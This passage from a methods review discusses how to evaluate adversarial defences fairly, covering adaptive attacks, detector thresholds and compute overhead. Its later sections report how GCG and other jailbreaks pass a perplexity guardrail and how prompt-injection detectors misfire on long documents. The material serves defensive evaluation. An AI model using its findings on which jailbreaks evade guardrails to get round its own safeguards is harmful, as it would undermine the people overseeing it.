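The three versions perform almost equally well against the weaker attack, which uses the same gradient shortcut as the *GateDrain* tests. Anyone relying on that attack would choose the structural similarity version, which has 6 points more clean accuracy and appears to give up almost no robustness. The stronger attack leaves that version nearly defenceless. Using separate benign images to choose the version would not have prevented this mistake, and a tight limit on clean-accuracy loss would have forced the same choice.

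On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses a single round with 100 noise steps, while Lee and Kim settled on eight rounds without guidance: four with 30 noise steps, two with 50 and two with 125. They also combine ten random runs into one prediction. Their robust accuracy was 55.8 per cent, 9 points above DiffPure's, at the same clean accuracy of about 90 per cent. Adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of up to 66.0 per cent with a model of the same size.

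They searched for the settings with the highest robust accuracy, arguing that proper validation is generally impossible because diffusion models are trained without attacked images. They describe using one fixed set of 512 images for all these experiments, so the search and the final result probably share images. With 512 images, the standard error is 2.2 points, and picking the best of 20 equally good settings would raise the measured accuracy by roughly 2 to 4 points. Luck could explain some of the 9-point gain but hardly all of it.

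Measured robustness also depends on the attack's settings. When the attacker used a shortened process with steps of 0.005, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.8 per cent. With coarser steps of 0.025, it appeared to be 62.9 per cent. More detailed attacks were not always stronger. Attacks computed through two and three rounds worked best against defences with three and five rounds, which is one reason to doubt the result for repeated JPEG compression. Lee and Kim tried six versions of the attack on their own defence, which gave robust accuracies from 55.8 to 62.7 per cent, and reported the lowest.

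### Random filters

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), found that many defences that filter inputs randomly are not random enough for the changing target to hinder an attacker. They reran published attacks on five randomised defences without averaging over random draws, changing only the number of steps and the step size. The attacks succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time. Against the random transformations from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, the original attack had used 30,000 gradient computations to reach 100 per cent success, while the attack without averaging reached 99 per cent with 1,000.

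An evaluator who sees a plain attack fail should therefore try more and smaller steps before concluding that the randomness stopped it. Gao and colleagues compare attacks by multiplying the number of steps by the number of random draws per step, so that no attack wins simply by using more computation. They still consider averaging useful against defences with enough randomness. One such defence, BaRT, draws on 25 kinds of transformation and randomises the strength of each. According to Gao and colleagues, it survived for three years, until Sitawarin and colleagues broke it with a complicated adaptive attack.

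Heavy randomness also lowers clean accuracy. Defenders usually respond by training the model on transformed images, but the better the model copes with the transformations, the less they protect it. Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Two equally common categories each produce a single number x, normally distributed around +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier reports the sign of x, and the attacker can shift x by ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Their formulas give these results for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1:

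| Version | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, same classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The theorem concerns the third column, where each improvement in clean accuracy removes some of the protection. Taking a majority vote removes all of it because the random shifts cancel out. The last column uses the same measure as most results above. By that measure, the defended model never does better than the undefended one, and it only has fewer correct answers that an attack could turn into wrong ones.

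The two measures can also disagree for real defences. When Lee and Kim combined 40 purification runs at 200 noise steps, clean accuracy rose by 8.2 points and robust accuracy over all inputs stayed about the same. The defender was better off, even though a larger share of the originally correct answers failed under attack. A sweep of a random defence should therefore include robust accuracy over all inputs, not only the share of correct answers that survive attack.

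### Noise followed by a bilateral filter

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) provide the best positive evidence in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. They add random noise to each image and then apply a bilateral filter many times. This filter averages neighbouring pixels but gives little weight to those with very different colours, so it smooths texture and keeps edges. They also use these steps during training, which they combine with adversarial training.

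The main test was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs little manual tuning. The results below are for CIFAR-10. The first column gives the network type, the number of training epochs, and the number of filter passes in training and in use.

| Model | Clean, without / with defence | AutoAttack, without / with defence | With defence, attack averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs, 10/50 passes | 87.4% / 86.3% | 58.3% / 67.2% | 62.4% |
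| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs, 10/50 passes | 89.0% / 87.7% | 61.6% / 68.6% | 63.7% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs, 20/80 passes | 89.0% / 88.2% | 61.6% / 69.6% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs, 20/80 passes | 90.1% / 90.5% | 64.4% / 73.1% | 70.9% |

Under standard AutoAttack, the defence adds 7 to 9 points of robust accuracy. That version does not average over the noise, and when the attacker does, the gain falls to 2 to 6.5 points. The second figure is the one to use. It is still a real improvement for a loss of about 1 point of clean accuracy or less, and the most heavily trained model in the table lost none. Training took too many resources to repeat, so the results don't show how much the gain varies between training runs.

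The averaging attack also changes the measured benefit of extra passes. On the WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs, increasing the passes from 10/50 to 20/80 adds 1 point under standard AutoAttack and 3.5 points under the averaged version. A defender who saw only the standard results might decide that the extra passes were not worth the computation.

Stalder and colleagues also used several forms of PGD and an attack of their own, and found gains of at least 5.5 points at the main perturbation sizes. One form of PGD averaged over only two noise draws per step, compared with Lee and Kim's 20. Their own attack computes the perturbation on images passed through the bilateral filter without the noise. They reason that this matches the defence's average output because the noise averages to zero, but the match is only approximate, since the filter's weights depend on the noisy pixel values. They acknowledge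 that the filter may hide useful gradients, which may account for some of the gain against large perturbations.

They chose the filter settings using FGSM, the weakest of their attacks, and mention no separate validation set for that search. Their tests on a smaller network suggest that FGSM results can be misleading. Under FGSM, their best preprocessor and a fast form of adversarial training scored almost the same, at 43.9 and 43.7 per cent. Under PGD with averaging, the preprocessor scored 30.8 per cent and adversarial training 40.3. Settings chosen with the stronger attack might have been different, and perhaps better.

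AutoAttack, even with averaging, may not be the strongest test. Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 63.6 per cent under the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, but at 46.8 per cent under PGD with averaging. They also found that purification made adversarially trained classifiers less robust, with 100 noise steps lowering one model's robust accuracy from 69.0 to 58.2 per cent. The noise-and-filter defence instead raised robust accuracy, possibly because Stalder and colleagues trained their classifiers with the preprocessor in place, while Lee and Kim added the purifier to classifiers that were already trained.

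### Attacking every setting

Using separate benign data prevents a defender from picking a setting for its lucky score on the test images, but a weak attack can still overstate the robustness of every setting, or of some settings more than others. The defender therefore has to repeat the sweep under the strongest attack available and adjust the attack for each setting. If the filter is random, the defender should increase the number of draws until robust accuracy stops falling. Filters with several rounds should also be tested with attacks computed through fewer rounds. For each setting, the defender should report the lowest robust accuracy that any of these attacks produced.

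Repeating the sweep with an adaptive attack is practical for JPEG compression or a median filter, since the attack needs little more computing time than the fixed one. It is much harder for purification, where Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment with gradients through 30 runs of the diffusion model would take almost ten days on a single A100 graphics processor. A sweep of eight such settings would take nearly 80 days. A defender without that much computing time could run a shorter attack on every setting, then the full attack on the chosen setting and its neighbours. The shorter attack may rank the settings wrongly, so the report should state which settings received the full attack.

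If defenders change the setting because of the adaptive results, the attack has become part of the selection, and they should run the sweep on validation images, like the simulated attacks discussed earlier. Otherwise, they can keep the original setting and report the whole sweep beside it. Gu and colleagues did this for their limit on cloud requests, keeping the rate they had calculated from normal demand and publishing results for other rates that turned away fewer honest users.

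## Alarm thresholds calibrated on benign inputs

A defender can set a detector's alarm threshold using only the scores that the detector gives to benign inputs. Gu and colleagues similarly used only benign data to set their limits on cloud requests.

### From scores to a threshold

The defender first fixes everything that affects the score, such as the filters and their strengths. They then score a set of benign validation inputs, choose an acceptable false positive rate, and set the threshold so that only that share of the inputs scores above it. Without changing the threshold, they then measure the false positive rate on new benign inputs and the detection rate on new attacked ones.

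Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give an exact version of this rule. Their detector examines the internal layers of an image classifier. Small networks, trained only on benign images, try to reconstruct the output of earlier layers from that of the last layer, and large errors at a few layers suggest an attack. A second test measures how easily slight changes to the image upset the classifier's answer. To set the threshold for the combined score, the defender sorts n benign scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

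k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the target false positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags an input only if its score is above the threshold. With 200 benign inputs and a 5 per cent target, 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, so the threshold is the 191st score and nine of the 200 inputs lie above it.

The formula uses n + 1 because it includes the next input. If that input is benign and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance is 10/201, just under 5 per cent. Letting ten of the 200 inputs exceed the threshold, which is the obvious reading of "5 per cent", gives 11/201, or 5.5 per cent. By the same formula, a 5 per cent target needs at least 19 benign inputs and a 1 per cent target at least 99.

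The benign inputs used to set the threshold must not have been used to build the detector. A detector usually gives lower scores to images from its own training data, so a threshold based on those images would be too low and cause extra false alarms on new images. Yun and colleagues fitted their detector to 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, used another 5,000 to put its two scores on a common scale, and set the threshold with 5,000 more.

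### How far the real rate can drift from the target

The rule keeps the false positive rate at or below the target on average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn, but any one set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. For a target rate α and n calibration inputs, the real rate has a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/n). With a 5 per cent target and 200 inputs, this is √(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A defender aiming for 5 per cent could easily get 3.5 or 6.5 per cent, and about one in 20 would fall outside the range from 2.4 to 8.3 per cent.

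Yun and colleagues measured this variation by calibrating their detector on 100 random subsets of each size and testing every threshold on the same 5,000 new images.

| Benign inputs used for the threshold | Calculated standard deviation | Measured standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 2.00 points |
| 250 | 1.4 | 1.17 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.59 |
| 2,500 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

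The measured values fall faster, probably because all the subsets came from the same 5,000 images, so the larger ones overlapped. When the team used all 5,000 images, the detector flagged 279 of the 5,000 new images, or 5.58 per cent.

A defender who needs to be confident that a particular threshold's false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent has to let fewer than 5 per cent of the benign calibration inputs exceed it. With 200 inputs, letting only four (2 per cent) exceed the threshold gives about 97 per cent confidence. With 5,000 inputs, the defender can let about 4.5 per cent exceed it and still have 95 per cent confidence.

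### The threshold and filters in feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues used the same 5 per cent target for the false positive rate of feature squeezing. They calibrated on about 500 images for MNIST, 550 for CIFAR-10 and 450 for ImageNet, and tested on about as many others. The false positive rates in testing were 3.98 per cent for MNIST, 4.93 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 8.33 per cent for ImageNet. The first two are within sampling error of the target. The ImageNet rate is 3.3 points above it, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could explain the gap but probably doesn't.

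Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only benign images, but they chose the combination of filters by its detection rate. For ImageNet, this led them to include 5-bit depth, although 3-bit depth detected more attacks when used alone (75.1 against 60.6 per cent). Choosing by detection rate may also have raised the false positive rate, because it favours combinations whose thresholds happen to be low, and a low threshold flags more benign images as well as more attacks.

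Benign scores could not have been used instead of the attacks to make this choice. The table lists some of the single filters for CIFAR-10, where the highest possible score is 2.

| Filter | Threshold for a 5 per cent target | Successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local means, mild | 0.277 | 48.4% |
| 5-bit depth | 0.330 | 30.9% |
| 4-bit depth | 0.793 | 44.6% |
| 2×2 median | 1.130 | 83.6% |
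| 3×3 median | 1.943 | 48.6% |
| 1-bit depth | 1.9997 | 1.3% |

For any one filter, a lower threshold makes the detector more sensitive, but it does not help in choosing between filters, although Xu and colleagues write that a lower threshold is always preferable. The filter with the lowest threshold was not the best on any of their three datasets, and on MNIST it was the worst of the four they tried. A mild filter gets a low threshold because it hardly changes the model's answers on benign images, but it may not undo many attacks either. Benign scores can still rule out hopeless filters. Reducing CIFAR-10 images to 1 bit disturbs benign predictions so badly that the threshold has to be almost at the maximum, where hardly any attack can exceed it.

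### Choosing the target

The target false positive rate is also a setting, and detection rates can change a lot with it. Xu and colleagues compared their detector, feature squeezing, with MagNet, which filters images with a trained neural network. For a fair comparison, they made their thresholds stricter to match MagNet's false positive rates of 0.40 per cent on MNIST and 1.28 per cent on CIFAR-10. This reduced the share of successful attacks that feature squeezing detected from 98.2 to 78.8 per cent on MNIST and from 84.5 to 61.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. MagNet detected more on MNIST (95.6 per cent) and fewer on CIFAR-10 (50.5 per cent). The MNIST comparison is based on about two false alarms in 500 images, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.05 to 1.4 per cent.

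For a detector in front of a classifier, a clean-loss budget can decide the target. Yun and colleagues count a benign image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector raises no alarm. They count an attacked image as handled if the label is correct or the detector flags it. These are their results on CIFAR-10 under FGSM:

| Target false positive rate | Clean accuracy | Attacked images handled |
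|---|---|---|
| No detector | 92.5% | 25.8% |
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% |

A defender who can lose 2 points of clean accuracy would choose the 1 per cent target, and one who can lose 5 points would choose the 5 per cent target. If a share p of inputs are attacks, overall accuracy is (1 − p)C + pR, where C is the clean accuracy and R is the share of attacked images handled. With these figures, moving from the 1 per cent target to the 5 per cent target raises overall accuracy only if p is above about 14 per cent. The break-even value of p is lower if a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm.

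The figures in the right-hand column would be much worse under an adaptive attack. At a 5 per cent target, the system handled 99.3 per cent of images altered by ordinary PGD, but only 21 to 23 per cent when PGD also tried to lower the detector's score. Raising the target to 25 per cent increased this to 44 to 54 per cent. Because calibration on benign data fixes only the false-alarm rate, it can't guarantee any detection rate.

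### When the benign inputs change

A threshold is valid only for inputs like those used to set it. Yun and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to benign images while keeping the thresholds they had set on clean images.

| Target on clean images | Noise up to 4/255 | Noise up to 8/255 | Noise up to 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93% | 1.05% | 12.38% |
| 5% | 4.77% | 4.46% | 17.51% |
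| 10% | 9.27% | 8.04% | 22.16% |

Mild noise made little difference to the false positive rate. Strong noise multiplied it by 3.5 at the 5 per cent target and by 12 at the 1 per cent target, so a stricter threshold did not protect benign users from this increase. The true effect of strong noise is probably larger, because the test left out images on which the noise changed the classifier's prediction.

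They then tried five other changes with a 5 per cent target, first with the original threshold and then with a new one calibrated on images altered in the same way.

| Change to the benign images | Original threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser pixels | 78.78% | 4.88% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Blurring | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Changed brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Changed contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |

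Recalibration brought every false positive rate back to about 5 per cent, but Yun and colleagues do not report how many attacks the detector caught at the new thresholds. The threshold for pixelated images must have risen a lot, because nearly four in five benign ones exceeded the old threshold, so the detector now misses any attack that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

Another of their experiments gives some idea of how much detection is lost by calibrating on more kinds of benign input. It used a related score that requires the original image as well as the altered one, so nobody could use it to detect real attacks. The results are averages over 12 combinations of dataset and model. When the threshold came from cropped images alone, the false positive rate was 5.0 per cent on crops but 26.6 per cent on mirrored images and 22.3 per cent on noisy ones. Calibrating on a pool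 of all three brought these rates to between 4.3 and 5.6 per cent but lowered the detection rate from 96.1 to 88.4 per cent. I expect a similar loss whenever a detector has to tolerate a wider range of benign inputs.

### One detector on four kinds of document

Text detectors face larger differences in ordinary use. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors of prompt injection in *LongPIBench*. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The documents came from four tasks and ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives false positive rates for four of the detectors, first on synthetic documents and then on real ones.

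| Detector | Paper review | CV screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% / 68% | 41% / 49% | 95% / 100% | 73% / 46% |
| DataSentinel | 100% / 100% | 99% / 94% | 77% / 85% | 54% / 63% |
| Attention Tracker | 43% / 53% | 35% / 27% | 43% / 31% | 23% / 17% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With 100 synthetic documents per task, the margin of error is at most about 10 points, so the difference between 41 and 95 per cent for Prompt Guard 2 is too large to be due to chance. The first version of Prompt Guard rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed 37 to 98 per cent of the attacks on synthetic documents. Two other detectors flagged every benign document, and two flagged no documents, benign or attacked.

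Liu and colleagues do not state the detectors' thresholds, so their results can't show whether the scores fail to separate attacks from benign documents or the thresholds are wrong for long text. PIShield, a detector that examines a language model's internal features, raised no false alarms on the synthetic documents but missed 13 to 85 per cent of the attacks. A lower threshold might catch more of them. For the detectors that flag everything, a test on a few dozen benign documents from each task would have revealed the problem before any attack was run.

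At a fixed threshold, the false alarm rate can rise with document length alone. Liu and colleagues also split each document into segments and flagged the whole document if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms. If a benign document has 20 segments, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. To keep the rate at 5 per cent per document, the defender would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26 per cent per segment. It is simpler to calibrate on whole documents, using the highest segment score in each. For images, Xu and colleagues similarly calibrated on the largest score from several filters, which gave a slightly higher threshold than any of those filters needed alone.

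### A threshold set on harmful prompts

Some defenders set the threshold on other data altogether. A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter is meant to catch attacks such as GCG, which adds a string of optimised, usually unreadable tokens to a harmful request. GCG is one kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer a request that it should refuse.

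Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter and other guardrails and measured their delay and memory use. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ordinary language with no jailbreak added. The filter therefore lets all 100 through and flags only text with a higher perplexity than any of them.

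With Llama 3 8B as the protected model, the filter let through 62 per cent of GCG prompts and every prompt from the other eight jailbreak methods, an average of 95.8 per cent across the nine methods. With Vicuna 13B, it let through only 4 per cent of GCG prompts but still every prompt from the other eight.

The threshold rule probably explains part of the GCG result on Llama 3. The threshold was the maximum of the sample, which one odd prompt can push very high. If the team had let 5 per cent of the same requests exceed the threshold, it would have been lower and might have caught some of the 62 per cent. But the threshold was the same for both models, so the difference between 62 and 4 per cent must come from the attack strings, which GCG optimises separately for each model.

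For the other eight methods, the signal is more likely to be the weakness. Most of them use readable text, and there is no reason to expect a language model to assign a fluent jailbreak a lower probability than a fluent question. If their prompts had the same perplexity distribution as benign ones, a threshold with a 5 per cent false positive rate would catch about 5 per cent of them. Even if that threshold caught every GCG prompt, the average pass rate would fall only from 95.8 to about 84 per cent. On that assumption, the threshold rule accounts for at most 11 or 12 points and the signal for the rest. This is an estimate, because Wang and colleagues tested only one threshold. Repeating the test with thresholds set on benign prompts at false positive rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent would show how much each contributes.

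The filter had the lowest false positive rate of all the guardrails on OR-Bench, a set of benign prompts that look harmful. This is expected, because the threshold is so high that nearly everything passes. The result also provides little evidence about other traffic, since OR-Bench prompts resemble the requests used to set the threshold. Program code, tables or text in another language could have much higher perplexity, and setting the threshold at the maximum perplexity of harmful requests doesn't limit false alarms on such inputs.

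### Reporting a threshold

A paper should state which benign inputs were used to set the threshold, how many there were, and whether they were also used to build the detector. It should give the target false positive rate, the rate achieved on new benign inputs, and the number of false alarms that rate is based on. It should also report the same measurement on benign data from other sources, with the threshold unchanged.

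| Detector | Data used for the threshold | Target | Result on new benign data | Benign data from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | About 450 to 550 benign images per dataset | 5% | 3.98% to 8.33% | None |
| Layer-inconsistency detector | 5,000 benign images | 5% | 5.58% | Noise and five other changes |
| Perplexity filter | 100 harmful requests | None | Lowest of the guardrails on OR-Bench | A second set of ordinary prompts |
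| Prompt injection detectors | Not stated | Not stated | 0% to 100%, depending on detector and task | Four tasks, with synthetic and real documents |

If the false-alarm rate on another source of benign inputs is far from the target, evaluators can recalibrate for that source and report the new threshold. They should also report the detection rate at that threshold under both fixed and adaptive attacks, since a higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

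## Measurements of time, memory and computation

A defence can stay within its limits on clean accuracy and false alarms and still be too slow or too large to use. Readers often cannot check this, because only about 5 per cent of the backdoor-defence papers discussed earlier reported execution time.

### Measures of overhead

*SoK*, the 2025 study of jailbreak guardrails that tested the perplexity filter, measures overhead with two subtractions:

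extra delay = T(defended) − T(undefended)

extra memory = M(defended) − M(undefended)

T is the average response time and M is the peak use of graphics memory. Some researchers report the latency ratio, T(defended) / T(undefended), where 1 means no overhead. Throughput is the number of inputs a system processes per second. Counts of network passes or arithmetic operations measure computation independently of the hardware.

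In an example with invented figures, a classifier takes 20 milliseconds per image, a filter adds 2 milliseconds, and a purifier adds 100 network passes of 20 milliseconds each.

| Measure | No defence | Filter | Purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 20 ms | 22 ms | 2,020 ms |
| Extra delay | – | 2 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Latency ratio | 1 | 1.1 | 101 |
| Images per second on one processor | 50 | 45 | 0.5 |
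| Processors needed for 1,000 images per second | 20 | 22 | 2,020 |
| Network passes per image | 1 | 1 | 101 |

The number of processors needed is the arrival rate multiplied by the time per image, so the filter needs 1,000 × 0.022 = 22 processors. This assumes that each processor handles one image at a time and is never idle. A real service would need spare capacity for busy moments.

The latency ratio depends on the size of the protected model. A purifier that adds two seconds has a ratio of 101 if the classifier takes 20 milliseconds and 11 if it takes 200. Papers should therefore give the undefended time next to any ratio.

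The amount of hardware needed tends to rise in steps as memory use grows. If a processor has 80 gigabytes of memory and the model uses 60, a defence that needs another 15 requires no new hardware, but one that needs 25 requires a second processor.

### Making timings comparable

In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey attacks that slow models down. Their advice on measuring such attacks applies equally to measuring the resources a defence uses. They ask researchers to match the slowed system and its baseline on model, hardware, batch size and number of simultaneous requests. Batch size matters because a graphics processor can often handle 32 images together in much less than 32 times the time it needs for one. A defence timed on large batches will therefore look misleadingly fast per image next to a baseline timed on single images.

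Start-up work or other programs on the machine may distort a single timing, so researchers should repeat it. But timing one image 100 times shows only the measurement noise, and Gu and colleagues warn against treating such repeats as 100 independent samples. To show how the delay varies between inputs, researchers need to time many different inputs.

The average can also hide slow cases. Suppose a defended system takes 20 milliseconds on 95 per cent of camera frames and 220 on the rest. If the camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, the system misses the deadline on one frame in 20, even though its average time is 30 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the times within which 50, 95 and 99 per cent of requests finish, known as P50, P95 and P99. For systems with deadlines, they prefer the increase in the share of missed deadlines to the ratio of the shares with and without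 the defence, because a well-designed system misses almost none without the defence and the ratio may be undefined.

The slowest requests also take much longer when a system is near capacity, because requests start to queue. In the *GateDrain* experiments, the attack raised demand on the cloud to 2.16 times its normal level. The P99 delay for benign users rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

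Even a careful timing is hard to compare with one from another paper. Gu and colleagues point out that nobody can interpret a wall-clock time without knowing the exact processor, batch size and serving software. They recommend reporting at least one count that does not depend on the implementation. If one defence takes 40 milliseconds on an old processor and another takes 10 on a new one, the times do not show which needs less computation. But if the first takes 5 passes through a network and the second takes 20 through the same network, the first needs less.

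Evaluations should report measured time alongside any count, because time does not always rise in proportion to the count. One attack in the survey targets the step in which an object detector compares overlapping candidate boxes and discards duplicates. It multiplied the number of candidate boxes by about 188 but the total response time by only 2.7, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The count must also cover the work that takes the time. For this step, that work depends on the number of boxes that enter, and a fixed limit often caps the number that come out.

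### Nine defences that optimise for each input

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine defences that adjust the input or the model for each image. They attacked each defence using knowledge of how it worked, and timed it against the same model without the defence. The results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control).

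| Defence | Latency ratio | Robust accuracy, earlier test | Robust accuracy, re-evaluated | Same model, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2 | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| IMF | 4 | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 8 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-Purifier | 40 | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | 46 | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control | 59 | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 176 | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
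| Contrastive purifier | 407 | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SOAP | 518 | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The earlier figures come from the inventors' own papers, except the one for closed-loop control. Its inventors reported 50 per cent, but Croce and colleagues got 34.5 per cent when they repeated that test on a model they had trained themselves.

All nine defences did worse on re-evaluation, and four lost more than half of their apparent robustness. Five of the nine (SODEF, the anti-adversary layer, AID-Purifier, HD and the contrastive purifier) were built on models that already resisted attacks. None of these five improved its model, although they increased its running time by a factor of 2 to 407.

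Four of them appeared to make the model worse, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Several of the tests used only 1,000 images, so a gap of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance, and the evidence that these defences do not help is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. HD, for example, was 2 points worse on one model and about the same on two others. Unlike on CIFAR-10, AID-Purifier did help on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5 to 29.1 per cent, or to 25.0 per cent under a longer attack. But the undefended model was unusually weak, and ordinary adversarial training can exceed 40 per cent on SVHN with no extra computation per image.

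The anti-adversary layer shows how a defence can use computation without making the model more robust. It takes the classifier's first answer and changes the image to increase the classifier's confidence in that answer. Apart from rare rounding effects, the answer stays the same, so an image that fools the classifier still fools it. But the extra confidence flattens the gradients and scores that many attacks rely on. An attack that used only the predicted label got the same result with and without the layer.

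Some of the earlier tests were also weaker than they seemed. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the model. Researchers who ran it on the undefended model and then passed the results through the defence were therefore testing the defence mostly on clean images. When Croce and colleagues tested SODEF this way, robust accuracy was 60.9 per cent. It fell to 52.2 per cent when they kept the strongest perturbation for every image, whether or not it had fooled the model.

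The number of passes explains some of the running times. HD needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes and took 46 times as long as the bare model. Closed-loop control needs only 5 forward and 4 backward passes but took 59 times as long. The count omits other work, such as projecting the activations of each layer, and the code may have been inefficient. A reader who saw only the running time could not tell that a better implementation might be much faster.

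Defences that need a lot of memory or computation are also harder to test. The contrastive purifier normally processes 512 images at a time on several graphics processors. To run it on a single processor, Croce and colleagues cut the batch to 50, which may have weakened the defence. They attacked HD through 5 of its 20 steps for a similar reason.

They conclude that researchers should weigh gains in robustness against the computation required. ADP had the largest gain of the nine, from 0 to 33.7 per cent, and looks worthwhile if the alternative is an unprotected model. But the model underneath HD reached 63.0 per cent with a single pass, because its designers had done the extra computation once, in training. ADP takes 176 times the model's running time on every image and still scores almost 30 points lower. It may suit a defender who cannot retrain the model, but that defender should know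 how much robustness and speed they lose by not retraining.

A defence applied after training can leave inference time unchanged. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) change only the last layer of a trained classifier. They pass the training images through the network, find the main directions in which its internal features vary, and select those that are most useful and hardest to disturb. They then rewrite the last layer's weights to ignore the other directions. The new layer has the same number of weights as the old one, so the latency ratio is 1. They report consistent gains in robustness. Unlike an image filter, the method requires access to the model's weights and training data.

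### Does extra computation burden the attacker more?

Croce and colleagues suggest that a defence's heavy computation could be an advantage if it forced the attacker to do even more. An attacker usually has to run a purifier many times and compute gradients through it, while the defender runs it once. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) designed a defence around this idea in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*. It starts from DiffPure, the diffusion purifier discussed earlier, and adds a network that pushes the image away from the attacker's direction at every step. One version then runs a second purification path on a recoloured copy of the image, so an attacker has to compute gradients through both paths.

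They timed purification and an adaptive attack on four images, using one V100 graphics processor. The attack averaged its gradients over 20 random draws.

| Defence | Time to purify | Time to attack | Attack time / purification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 35 s | 2,509 s | 71 |
| New defence, one path | 35 s | 2,504 s | 72 |
| New defence, two paths | 73 s | 7,517 s | 103 |

Adding a second purification path doubled the defender's time and tripled the attacker's. These figures are rough, because the two-path purification time had a standard deviation of 34 seconds over five runs. In another set of timings in the same paper, the attack on two paths took almost 12 times as long as the attack on DiffPure, not three times.

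The defender, however, spends extra time on every input, while the attacker spends it only on attacked ones. On these four images, the second path added 38 seconds for the defender and 5,008 for the attacker, a ratio of about 133. If fewer than one input in 133 is an attack, the defender's total time rises by more than the attacker's. At most services, attacks make up a far smaller share of inputs than that.

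An attacker may also be able to reuse an attack. Gu and colleagues separate the one-time effort of developing an attack from the effort of each use. Someone who spends six hours optimising a sticker for a road sign can show it to every passing car without further optimisation. The measured attack time is not a minimum either, since a shorter attack may work as well or better, as some of Lee and Kim's did.

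The two-path defence took more resources to attack than DiffPure but showed little measurable gain in robustness. Under the attack in the table, its robust accuracy was 81.3 per cent and DiffPure's was 80.9, a difference well within the error of either figure. Under PGD with averaging, the scores were 53.1 and 46.9 per cent. These scores fit a sample of 32 or 64 images, so the difference would be two or four images. The two-path defence did far better against DiffAttack, at 93.8 per cent to 46.9, but Yeh and colleagues explain that DiffAttack computes gradients through only one of the paths. It is therefore not fully adapted to the defence. They also acknowledge that they may have overestimated robustness because they approximated the gradients.

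Anyone evaluating the defence needs the same computing resources as an attacker. One set of tests on eight V100 GPUs took less than a day for DiffPure and two days for the two-path defence. If researchers run shorter attacks to reduce computation, the defence will look more robust for that reason alone.

At about 9 seconds per image, DiffPure would need roughly 8,800 V100s to purify 1,000 images a second. The V100 dates from 2017, and purification time is roughly proportional to the number of denoising steps, so newer hardware and a purifier with fewer steps could greatly reduce the number of GPUs needed. Purification still takes far more computation than simple filters. In the comparison with MOAT, the purifier used over 100 times as many operations as the classifier it protected. The repeated rounds that Lee and Kim used to gain robustness would multiply the number of operations again.

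### Guardrails for language models

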